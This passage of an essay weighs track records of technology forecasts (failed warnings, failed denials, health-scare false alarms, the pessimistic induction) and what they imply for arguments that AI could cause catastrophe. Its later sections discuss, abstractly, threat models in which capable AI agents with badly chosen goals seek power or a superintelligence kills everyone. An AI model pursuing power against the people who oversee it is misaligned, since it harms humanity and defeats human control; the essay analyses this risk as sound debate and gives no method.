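The comparison is also slightly unfair to Russell, who concluded only that it would be prudent to prepare. An equally modest version of the coffee argument would conclude only that AI *might* turn out to be safe, which very few people deny. The coffee argument sounds absurd mainly because it concludes that AI will be safe.

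Alexander adds in a footnote that the fear of coffee was not actually wrong. Kings and queens worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and people did meet in them to organize, which he says contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The same reply works for other items on skeptics' lists. LeCun said that the Church feared the printing press would cost it control of its dogma, and it did lose that control during the Reformation. In such cases the people who warned were right about the effect, and later readers disagree with them only about whether it was bad.

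This reply means that the number of failures on the list depends on how strictly someone scores it, though some warnings still count as failures. Victorian doctors worried that train journeys were driving passengers insane, but there was no epidemic of railway madness. Most of the listed warnings also concerned limited harms, such as injured passengers or disobedient believers, so even a fair count would be an imperfect guide to warnings of extinction.

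### The failed denials under the same test

A *failed denial* is a confident statement, later proved wrong, that a technology is impossible or far off. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird checked the best-known examples, and several are less clear than they look.

Fermi's "remote possibility" is the best example. Aird argued that the forecast may not have been a mistake, because Fermi explained that he meant 10 percent. Things with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, and only a larger set of Fermi's forecasts could show whether he was overconfident. Most people who hear "remote possibility" imagine a far smaller number, so this may have been a failure of communication.

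A commenter answered that the difference hardly matters in practice, because the public can't learn from experts whether a technology is coming if experts who privately put the chance at 10 percent call it remote. The commenter added that the AI debate would look very different if everyone knew that Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars meant a 10 percent chance. Aird replied that listeners can at least ask for a number, as happened with Fermi. Both have a point, since Fermi's remark is a good reason to distrust dismissive words but poor evidence that experts' underlying estimates are wrong.

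Wilbur Wright's forecast that flight was fifty years away comes from a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled making it to his brother Orville in 1901. Aird suggests that Wright may have made the story up because it flattered him, misremembered it as a better story than it was, or only been expressing frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, during years of work on the problem, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish. Aird also looked up the first and last entries on a popular list of eminent people who had called flight impossible. He could confirm the first, but found the last only on inspirational websites that gave no source.

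He also doubted the Hiroshima example. Yudkowsky points out that most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines, but they were surprised because governments had kept the work secret. Few of them had made a forecast that could fail. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that AI research may also become secret by the time it matters, in which case only insiders would have much warning.

One commenter objected that Aird's fact-checks had found everything accurate and that he had offered only speculation about Wright. This objection is too harsh, since Aird claimed only that the evidence was weaker than it looked, and a flattering story told seven years later is weak evidence. Another commenter made the better objection that these cases are probably no more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and that anyone who wants to excuse a forecast can always find a reason.

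That objection applies to both lists. People excuse failed denials by saying the expert meant 10 percent, and failed warnings by saying they were partly right. A reader who accepts one kind of excuse should accept the other when it is equally well supported. The lists are also equally narrow. Writers who worry about AI keep citing the same few physicists and inventors, while LeCun, Andreessen, Ng and the psychologist Steven Pinker have all recommended the same website.

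Kokotajlo suggested a less biased sample of denials. The research group AI Impacts had compiled a list of technologies that advanced suddenly and far ahead of the previous trend, and someone could check how many of them surprised the experts of the day. These technologies are probably more surprising than most, but nobody chose them because an expert had wrongly dismissed them.

### One working path is enough

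Even with fair samples, we have reason to expect claims that a technology is impossible to fail more often than other forecasts. In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern argues that a technology needs only one way to work, while someone who calls it impossible has to rule out every way. Critics of the Wright brothers could have been right that the brothers' methods would never lead to birdlike flight, but wrong to conclude that people could not fly. Balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all get people into the air without copying a bird.

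Suppose a design has five parts that must all work, and each has a 50 percent chance. A critic who assumes the parts are independent will multiply these chances and give the design about a 3 percent chance of working. Now suppose engineers have three independent ways to make each part, each with a 50 percent chance. At least one of the three will work with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, so the chance of making all five parts is 0.875⁵, or about 51 percent. The critic was right about the original design, but the technology is still more likely than not to work. The leaders of the Manhattan Project followed this principle when they pursued several methods of making bomb material at once, since they needed only one to succeed.

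The calculation exaggerates the effect if the alternatives can fail for the same reason, and Gwern allows for two exceptions. First, a law of physics can rule out every path, which is why experts could safely dismiss perpetual motion. Second, every path may depend on the same difficult step. Gwern's example is selecting human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and probably only one procedure for this works. Rutherford's argument fits neither exception, because it was a good case against using protons and the path that succeeded used neutrons.

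Predicting that nobody will build a machine within ten years is also much safer than predicting that nobody ever will, because the first prediction requires every path to fail only for ten years. So the asymmetry counts more against claims that a technology is impossible than against claims that it is some way off.

This point also applies to some claims made by people who fear AI. A method for controlling a superintelligence would itself be a technology, and Yampolskiy denies that anyone can ever build one, so he has to rule out every method. He seems to see this, because he compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, which a general law forbids. But his premises, as Koçak and colleagues set them out, include that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs and that AI systems will modify themselves. These are serious difficulties, but neither is a law of nature like the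 conservation of energy.

A disaster also needs only one path, so anyone who promises that AI will be safe has to rule out all of them. If there are several safeguards, though, a disaster happens only if they all fail, and anyone who predicts one has to explain why they would. Which side has the harder task depends on how independent the safeguards are.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

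People who hear a warning can act on it and prevent the disaster it predicts. LeCun told Griffiths that in the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and that the American government funded Project Orion, a spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions. By his account, people dropped such ideas because they were too dangerous, which he meant as evidence that people stop when a technology is unsafe. But a list of failed warnings could include a 1955 prediction that nuclear cars would poison the cities, even though people may have prevented that disaster by heeding such warnings.

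Suppose there are 100 warnings, of which 40 are correct. People act in time on half of the correct ones and ignore the other half, so 20 disasters follow. An archivist who counts a warning as failed whenever no disaster followed will report that 80 percent of warnings fail, although only 60 percent were mistaken.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, anyone who warned of it can say the warning prevented it. Outsiders can sometimes check this by looking at people who ignored the warning. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would break down when 99 became 00. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Italy did much less and also had little trouble, so the danger was probably smaller than many people feared, although Italians may have benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

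Acting on a mistaken warning can do harm. Slow Boring argues that activists in the 1970s greatly exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power and helped bring about rules that made it uneconomical, which led countries to burn more coal. A skeptic could therefore make a stronger list than the one in the clippings by collecting warnings that people regretted heeding. That list would at least show that false alarms can do harm, which the clippings about bicycles seldom show.

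Denials can also change the outcome. Ord notes that Rutherford's speech was partly self-defeating, because it irritated Szilard into looking for a way around it. Aird thought this made Rutherford's error less surprising. A commenter disagreed, arguing that Rutherford could hardly have expected to inspire the discovery, so the episode shows how unpredictable technology is. The commenter added that confident denials would be an even worse guide than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest if they regularly provoked people into refuting them. Aird partly agreed, but expects this effect to be small compared with ordinary error.

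### Extinction forecasts and the survivors who judge them

Andreessen also compares people who fear AI to the apocalypse cults that have wrongly predicted the end of the world for centuries. But no list of past extinction forecasts could contain a correct one, because nobody would be left to compile it. People looking back at such forecasts will find that all of them failed, whether their civilization has been safe or extremely lucky. This form of survivorship bias is sometimes called the *anthropic shadow*.

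Some people conclude from this filter that history contains basically no information about the risk of extinction, because the past looks the same to survivors whether their chance of getting through it was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Others reply that survival is still evidence of safety. Suppose humanity has survived twenty dangers, and either each had a 10 percent chance of ending it or each had a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of surviving all twenty is 12 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second, so survival favors the lower risk by about 8 to 1. The first group would put the odds at 1 to 1, because in either case anyone able to look will find that they survived.

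A standard example supports the second view. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and every one of them misses. It is far more likely that they missed on purpose than by chance, and it would be strange for the prisoner to dismiss the matter because he could not have observed any other outcome. Defenders of the first view can answer that if there are a great many inhabited planets, some will have survivors however high the risk is, and those survivors will reason exactly as we do. Philosophers have not settled whether the number of other observers should matter. The prisoner example is still quite convincing, and it makes the claim that we can learn nothing from survival look too strong.

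Winning this dispute would not help skeptics much, however, because surviving twenty dangers is evidence only about dangers of those kinds. Nobody has yet lived alongside a machine far more intelligent than people, so humanity has no record of surviving one. When a cult predicts the end of the world, there is no real danger to survive, so the failed prediction is not evidence about any other risk.

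The filter also has a large effect only when a disaster would kill nearly everyone. People in this debate often cite lists of nuclear false alarms and laboratory leaks as evidence that we owe our existence to luck. Critics object that even a full nuclear war would probably have left most people alive, and that the survivors would have written about it at length. Suppose a war that kills a quarter of humanity has a 50 percent chance of happening. If we count the people left alive in both outcomes, 43 percent of them would remember the war, so the records people see would make war look only slightly less likely than it was. The filter makes no difference for warnings about coffee, trains and the printing press.

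So the filter is a good reason not to take comfort from the failure of every past extinction forecast. But it isn't a reason to raise the probability of extinction or to treat old prophecies as near misses. Survivors can still criticize an extinction forecast by examining the reasons behind it. Physicists, for example, could check the argument that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without waiting to see whether it did. Survivors can also count close calls, such as the missile alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged to be false in 1983, and they would find more if such alarms had been more frequent.

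### Where the two kinds of list differ

People compiled both the lists of failed warnings and the lists of failed denials by looking for forecasts that failed, so neither kind of list can show how often such forecasts fail. But it is usually easier to establish that a particular denial was wrong. A working reactor proves that reactors are possible, whereas a decade without the predicted harm proves a warning wrong only if the warning had a deadline and nobody acted on it.

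Lists of forecasts also omit correct denials and correct warnings for different reasons. Correct denials are dull, and few people write histories of machines that never worked, so denials look less reliable than they are. Correct warnings often become famous, as with lead and tobacco, and a skeptic has to leave them out. But people may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm if they acted on it in time, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct warning about extinction.

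The lists also support compatible conclusions. One can consistently think that experts underestimate what engineers can build and that the public overestimates the harm it will do, because failed denials concern feasibility and failed warnings concern behavior. Rutherford's mistake therefore does not rebut LeCun, who expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, and the panic over coffee is no reason to doubt that they will.

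## What fairer samples of failed warnings and failed theories show

People have tried two ways to improve on a list made by looking for failures. They have checked whether each item on someone else's list of health scares really failed, and they have sampled scientific theories by a rule that ignores how the theories turned out.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a book of cases in which people had ignored early warnings about hazards. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings*, tries to fill that gap. For the chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases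 that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each one against the science.

They counted only four cases as false alarms. To count, a case had to meet two conditions proposed in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007): a government must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence must justify at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist.

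| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The saccharin alarm began when the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer. The United States required a warning label in 1977, but the mechanism behind the rats' cancer appears to be irrelevant in humans. American regulators also held back irradiated food for years, although international reviews have found it safe to eat. The other two false alarms were about natural diseases, so they are not failed warnings about a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more corn to make up for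 a blight that did much less damage than the department expected.

The second disease was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Experts had several reasons to expect an epidemic. One was a pattern drawn from three cases, the major US flu epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year interval and another epidemic in about 1977. The government vaccinated 40 million people and then stopped, partly because some of them had developed a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given how many people such a virus could have killed.

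### How far the count can be trusted

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of precaution. Lieberman and Kwon's *Facts Versus Fears* (1998), a review of supposedly unfounded health scares, is a source for 28 of them. These critics had good reason to choose their best examples, yet about a third of the alarms they dismissed were about real dangers, including passive smoking, asbestos in schools and damage to the ozone layer. Other lists of failed warnings are therefore likely to include some that were correct.

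Hansen and Tickner conclude more broadly that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings and that fear of them is misplaced. Their data can't support this. Only 4 of the 88 alleged false alarms proved to be real when checked, but nobody counted all the precautionary rules that governments have made, so the share that were unnecessary is unknown. The agency's ignored warnings were also a selection, so comparing the two numbers can't establish which mistake is more common.

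The count of four false alarms also depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all 32 uncertain risks proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 percent. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as well would raise the share to 53 percent, but that would overstate the critics' case, since those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Among only the cases with a clear verdict, there were 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, or one false alarm in eight.

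The rule about government action excludes some of the most famous scares. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but many parents had meanwhile refused the vaccine. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so it counts as an alarm that no government acted on. Newspaper warnings about the dangers of bicycles would usually count the same way. The low count therefore doesn't refute LeCun or Andreessen, because their lists are about panic rather than regulation.

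Some of the verdicts are also hard to reconcile. Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because critics who considered only accidents and radiation leaks had overlooked radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. But they count food irradiation as one after looking only at consumers' health, though they concede that they can't rule out dangers to workers or from terrorists. If they had treated irradiation like nuclear power, only three false alarms would be left. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the whole list, which lets readers do so.

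### Earlier warnings of extinction

Most of these alarms were about cancer and pollution, so they are poor precedents for a warning that everyone will die. Skeptics often say that such warnings are common too. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel on AI that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would be the end of the world. An essayist worried about AI took this literally and searched for those warnings.

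The essayist found the Victorian fear that train travel caused madness, but nobody who had offered a plausible way for trains to end the world. New Yorkers were afraid of electricity after the lineman John Feeks died in the overhead wires in 1889. Their fear was reasonable, since the wires were killing people. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. This was a real extinction warning, but experts in the relevant physics agreed there was no danger. Programmers who worried about the year 2000 bug knew how to fix it. The essayist found no credible claim that nuclear power stations could kill everyone.

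The search covered five technologies and found no case in which many leading experts thought their own field might cause human extinction, as many AI researchers do. If that is right, such warnings have no track record, good or bad, so skeptics can't cite a bad one.

The five technologies are also a small, convenient sample. Most were examples that skeptics favor because the fears now look silly, and the essayist treated nuclear weapons separately. A wider search would have included physicists' worry in 1942 about igniting the atmosphere, which proved groundless, and Drexler's warning in *Engines of Creation* that self-replicating machines could destroy all life. Nobody has built such machines, so that warning remains untested.

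Someone on a discussion forum asked how often arguments that sounded ridiculous but were hard to rebut had turned out to be right. They wanted a number they could use to judge how far to trust Yudkowsky's argument that AI will kill everyone. One reply cited a failed prediction. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear weapons left only three possible outcomes: extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a world government. In an earlier version, published in 1951, he had expected one of them by the end of the century.

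None of the three has happened. The person who suggested the example noted modest steps toward the third, such as the end of the Cold War and a more closely connected world economy, but these are far from a single government. They also thought that fear of nuclear war had probably helped prevent it. That would be a good reason to value Russell's warning, but he had said that avoiding war would require a world government, and so far the world has avoided it without one.

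The participants also discussed whether survivors can judge such an argument fairly. Suppose somebody makes Russell's argument on 100 planets, it is correct on 80 of them, and each of his three outcomes follows on a third of those 80. Suppose also that barbarians lose the text and that everyone survives on the 20 planets where the argument is wrong. People could then look back at the argument on about 27 planets with a world government and 20 without one. It was right on 57 percent of these planets, compared with 80 percent of all 100. Survivors would therefore underestimate how often such arguments are right, but they could still tell when one was wrong, because Russell had named an outcome in which people would be around to check.

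### Laudan's list of successful but false theories

Philosophers of science have argued about lists of failed theories for more than forty years. Their dispute matters here because the premises of conceptual reasoning come from accepted theories. If most of those theories turn out to be false, even a flawless derivation may start from a false premise.

*Scientific realists* believe our most successful theories are at least approximately true. Their main argument is that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, predicts the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion, and it is hard to see how a theory could do this if it were completely wrong about electrons.

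Laudan, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), replied with a list of twelve once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They include the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light consists of waves in the ether, an invisible substance that is not part of modern physics. Siméon Denis Poisson, who did not believe the wave theory, showed that Augustin Fresnel's version of it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. He meant this as an objection, because it sounds absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

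Laudan thought that for every successful theory whose central terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. If so, six out of seven successful theories have been wrong about what exists, and today's theories probably are too. Philosophers call this argument the *pessimistic induction*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes it as a challenge that comes directly from the history of science. But Laudan's ratio was a guess. He said that a proper test would require extensive sifting of the historical record, which he did not attempt.

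It is also odd to use present physics to show that the ether does not exist and then conclude that we shouldn't trust present physics. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* (Ruhmkorff, 2014) gives a version of the pessimistic induction that avoids this. It starts from the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that most current theories are true. Most past theories would then be false, because they differ significantly from ours. By induction, most current theories are false too, which contradicts the assumption.

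Even if Laudan's ratio were correct, it would not measure how often anticipations fail, because people can draw correct conclusions from false theories. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, worked out the maximum efficiency of any heat engine, a limit that engineers still use.

Critics have mostly attacked how Laudan chose his examples. In *Historical Inductions*, the philosopher Mizrahi says that Laudan cherry-picked them, perhaps without meaning to, and that Peter Vickers did the same in a newer list of twenty. A defender can answer that the lists are meant as counterexamples, not as a sample. Mizrahi replies that realists only claim that successful theories are *usually* close to the truth, and a few exceptions can't refute that, just as a few healthy smokers don't show that smoking is safe. This is again the difference between showing that something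 happens and showing that it happens reliably, except that the pessimists are now the ones relying on memorable cases.

### The base rate objection

Magnus and Callender (2004) argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that Laudan's ratio would not settle the dispute even if it were exactly right and how the examples were picked didn't matter. They build on Colin Howson, who made the base-rate objection against the realists in 2000, and Peter Lewis, who made it against the pessimists in 2001.

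Their example is a medical test that detects everyone who has a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 of every 1,000 people tested will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 2 percent chance of being ill, though she might think it is 95 percent. The proportion of all people who have the disease is the *base rate*, and ignoring it is the *base rate fallacy*.

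Success is like the positive test and truth is like the disease. With *T* for "the theory is true" and *S* for "the theory is successful", Bayes' rule gives

*P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T)]*

If half of all candidate theories are true, and every true theory succeeds but only 5 percent of false ones do, a successful theory is 95 percent likely to be true. That likelihood falls to 69 percent if one in ten candidates is true, and to 2 percent if one in 1,000 is. Realists therefore need to know how common true theories are among the candidates, which is close to what they were trying to prove.

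The pessimists have the same problem. Suppose past scientists proposed 121 theories, of which one was true and 120 were false, and that the true theory succeeded along with six of the false ones, or 5 percent. Six of the seven successful theories were then false, as Laudan guessed, even though success was a very good test. If half of the theories scientists now propose are true, about 95 percent of those that pass the same test will be true. A bad record for successful theories therefore doesn't show that success is a poor sign of truth, since the record may only reflect that most past theories were false.

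According to Lewis, only a thorough survey of past theories, including the unsuccessful ones, could show whether history supports the realists, and nobody had attempted one. Magnus and Callender doubt there is even a neutral way to count theories, because scientists held different versions of Newtonian mechanics at different times, and nobody can say how many theories that makes.

Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, defends both arguments against the charge of fallacy. Stathis Psillos argued that ignoring a base rate is sometimes proper, but Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds this defense inadequate. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory*, considers another reply, by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that Howson left out part of the realists' argument.

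The same objection applies to technology. If an inventor's argument passes every check that colleagues can think of, our confidence in it should still depend on how many unworkable ideas pass the same checks and how common workable ideas were to begin with.

### Mizrahi's random samples

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi tried to replace the hand-picked lists with a random sample. He searched an Oxford dictionary of chemistry, another of physics, and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and used a random number generator to choose 40. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned 3 and are still debating 5. His earlier attempt, with 40 theories and 40 laws, had also favored the optimists, though the philosopher K. Brad Wray called it preliminary.

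Of the 40 sampled entries, 32 (80 percent) are still accepted, so the true rate among all 1,046 entries probably lies between about 65 and 90 percent. That is enough to show that most of the entries in these books are still accepted. But a modern dictionary of chemistry mainly describes what chemists now believe, so it underrepresents abandoned theories, which is survivorship bias again. A chemist who sampled forty entries from a dictionary in 1770 would have counted phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, as accepted. The history book helps a little because it covers discarded theories, but historians also choose which failures to write about.

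Mizrahi also took two samples of 50 search results from recent journal articles that used words such as "posit". He found 32 current theoretical ideas in the life sciences and 42 in physics, and noted that both numbers are much larger than Laudan's 12. This comparison means very little, because reading 500 results instead of 50 would have lengthened his lists but not Laudan's. The articles also date from 1982 or later, and scientists rarely posit things they have already given up.

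Age causes a similar problem. Ludwig Fahrbach, whose figures Mizrahi cites, objects that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5 percent of all scientific work to date. A sample drawn in proportion to the amount of work will therefore contain mostly recent theories. These may have survived because they are better, but they have also had less time to fail. One could sample more fairly by taking theories from reference works printed in, say, 1780, 1850 and 1920 and checking which ones scientists still accept. This would measure how long accepted theories last, though it would still leave out most of the unsuccessful theories that Lewis wanted to count.

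Some of Mizrahi's verdicts are doubtful too. He lists the multiverse as debated in one sample and as a current idea in another. He calls jumping genes debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize for discovering them in 1983. He counts epigenesis as abandoned, but biologists still accept its main idea, that an embryo develops its parts gradually instead of starting as a complete miniature. Correcting the last two would raise the accepted entries from 32 to 34, so these mistakes don't help his case, but they show that the results of a random sample still depend on accurate scoring.

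The people who did this work all got results that suited them. Hansen and Tickner favor precaution and found few false alarms, the essayist was worried about AI and found no earlier warnings like those about AI, and Mizrahi had criticized the pessimistic induction before he found few dead theories. This doesn't mean that any of them cheated, but a random draw only prevents people from picking the cases. They can still choose a convenient population or settle doubtful verdicts in their own favor. Opponents could fairly easily agree on the population first and then score the same cases separately. A critic of precaution could start by scoring Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases without looking at their verdicts.

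## Which claim arguments for AI risk need

A low hit rate would weaken some arguments for AI risk more than others, depending on what they conclude. People who cite Szilard draw at least four conclusions about AI, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion about AI | What it needs | What Szilard's success adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can dismiss the danger just because it exists only in thought | The existence claim | Enough to prove it |
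| The danger deserves study or precaution | A modest probability | A little |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain | A method that is almost always right, or premises that others can check | Almost nothing |
| We should trust this particular thinker | That thinker's own record on similar questions | Nothing, unless the thinker is Szilard |

The first conclusion doesn't depend on the hit rate, because one genuine success refutes the claim that the method never works, whether it is right 1 percent or 90 percent of the time.

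The case for precaution depends on the hit rate, but a rough estimate is enough. People insure their houses without believing a fire is likely, and they would keep the policy if the chance turned out to be half what they had thought.

Near certainty is much harder to justify. If a method is right half the time, its conclusions deserve about 50 percent confidence before anyone looks at the details. Someone who is 95 percent sure needs further grounds, which usually come from the premises. For example, people can accept Clarke's figure for the height of a communications satellite without knowing how often conceptual reasoning is right, because they can redo the calculation.

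Trust in a thinker depends on their own past judgments. Similarly, a patient choosing a surgeon asks how that surgeon's operations have gone, and the results of the best surgeon of the 1930s would not answer that question.

### Inspecting the argument instead of the record

Some people think a method's record is only a substitute for judging the argument, so it hardly matters when people can read the argument and say which step fails. A teacher marking a proof, for example, doesn't look up how often the student has been right before.

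This would be right if people could always see which step fails, but flawed arguments often look sound. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The Earth is more than a hundred times older. Kelvin's colleagues could check his calculation without finding that it left out radioactive heating, which nobody had discovered yet.

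In a later case, the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature and have not destroyed the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument ignored the anthropic shadow, the selection effect that arises because only survivors can look back. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion that the collider was safe still held, but the experts who first accepted it had missed a serious gap in the argument.

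As with a positive test for a disease, the chance that an argument that passes inspection is sound therefore depends partly on the base rate, which here is the share of all arguments that are sound. The table shows the chance that a passing argument is sound, assuming every sound argument passes.

| Share of such arguments that are sound | If 1 in 5 flawed arguments passes | If 1 in 1,000 flawed arguments passes |
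|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 91 percent |
| 8 percent | 30 percent | 99 percent |
| 50 percent | 83 percent | 99.9 percent |

The figures in the left-hand column come from a track record. The record makes little difference when inspection is strict, as it is for a short derivation from tested laws, but a very large difference when inspection is lax. In the lax case, someone who says "just look at the argument" is asking readers to rely on a test that many bad arguments pass.

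Inspection seems to be a weak test of arguments about superintelligence. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen compares these arguments with relativity's claim that moving clocks run slow, which sounds absurd but which the evidence quickly forced physicists to accept. AI experts have looked at the same arguments about extinction for years and still disagree widely. If inspection reliably separated sound arguments from flawed ones, their opinions should have moved closer together.

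Nielsen thinks the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is hard, not because the people working on it are careless. The most convincing way to show that a superintelligence could kill everyone would be to describe exactly how, but publishing a workable method would itself be dangerous. Any method that people can describe in detail also does not require superhuman intelligence. So the argument has to stay vague where critics most want detail. Nielsen still takes the risk very seriously, and these obstacles make it equally hard to prove that there is no danger.

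### From soundness to a probability

In the formula of Ord and colleagues, let *X* now be a catastrophe caused by AI, and *A* the soundness of a particular argument for expecting one:

*P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)*

Suppose the catastrophe has a 0.9 chance of happening if the argument is sound and a 0.02 chance otherwise. A reader who gives the argument a 0.3 chance of being sound gets

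*0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.284*

A more skeptical reader, who gives it a 0.05 chance, gets

*0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064*

Neither reader should think catastrophe nearly certain, even though the argument's conclusion is that it is 90 percent likely. To reach even 80 percent, a reader would have to be about 89 percent sure that the argument is sound. But the skeptic, who thinks the argument is almost certainly flawed, still ends up with a risk of more than 6 percent, which is far higher than airline passengers would accept.

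The 0.02 is easy to overlook. A flaw in one argument for catastrophe is not evidence of safety, because AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way. Refuting the argument lowers the risk only to what it would have been without that argument, though critics sometimes write as if the risk had fallen to zero. Critics may think 0.02 is far too high, but setting it to zero only lowers the skeptic's answer from 6.4 to 4.5 percent.

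Ord and colleagues also split an argument's soundness into three parts: the general theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. Arguments about AI usually contain little calculation. The theory might be that capable agents with badly chosen goals will seek power, and the model might be that training will produce such agents. Someone who gives the theory a 60 percent chance of being right, and the model a 50 percent chance if the theory is right, gives the whole argument a 30 percent chance. A record of past arguments can help in judging each part separately. Kelvin's argument failed in its theory, which is a reason to doubt other arguments that depend on how complete the science is, but not a reason to doubt their calculations.

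A second argument helps if it could be sound when the first one isn't. If two independent arguments each have a 30 percent chance of being sound, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one is, and the risk in the example rises to about 47 percent. But most arguments for AI catastrophe share the premise that future systems will pursue goals fairly single-mindedly, so they would all fail if that premise were false.

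Nobody has measured how often arguments of this kind are sound, so any value of *P(A)* is a judgment. Jacob Steinhardt has offered one of the few explicit ones. His *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) argues that thinking about idealized agents can reveal problems that people would miss by looking only at present systems. In the same series of posts, he gave rough weights to the sources he uses to predict future AI, with 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems such as ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments, and 1.7 in total for everything else, including evolution, the economy and human beings. Thought experiments therefore have slightly less than a fifth of the weight.

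Steinhardt thinks many people rely almost entirely on current systems or almost entirely on thought experiments, and that neither approach is defensible. When a hypothesis comes from one of his three main sources and he can't strongly rule it out after an hour of thought, he gives it at least a 30 percent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. This is close to the example's 0.3 chance that an argument is sound, though it measures something slightly different. The figure is only his impression, and he says the right weights depend on the question. Someone who shares that impression has good reason to investigate AI risk but no reason to be certain of doom.

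### A lower bar for a bigger disaster

How high a probability has to be before people should act depends on what they could lose. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss *L* if the disaster were coming. It is worth taking, on average, when the probability *p* of the disaster satisfies

*p > C / L*

A precaution that costs $1 million is worthwhile against a loss of $10 million if the chance of the loss is above 10 percent. Against a loss of $1 billion, any chance above 0.1 percent is enough. If the precaution works only one time in ten, both thresholds rise tenfold.

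In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turns this principle into a slogan and accuses the editors of *Nature* of forgetting it when they told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He compares the case to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after engineers had warned that cold could damage its seals. NASA managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

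That comparison is only illustrative, since airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and people would develop a dangerous AI far less often. But Price is right that the burden of proof can be uneven. *Nature* could have safely dismissed the danger only if it were extremely confident that the worried experts were wrong, while those experts can justify studying the danger just by showing that they might be right. Rabi applied the same principle to Fermi's 10 percent estimate.

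Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider to show how strict the standard becomes when everyone's life is at stake. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths for the knowledge the collider brings. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They conclude that the safety report alone was not enough to justify running the collider, not that the collider was dangerous.

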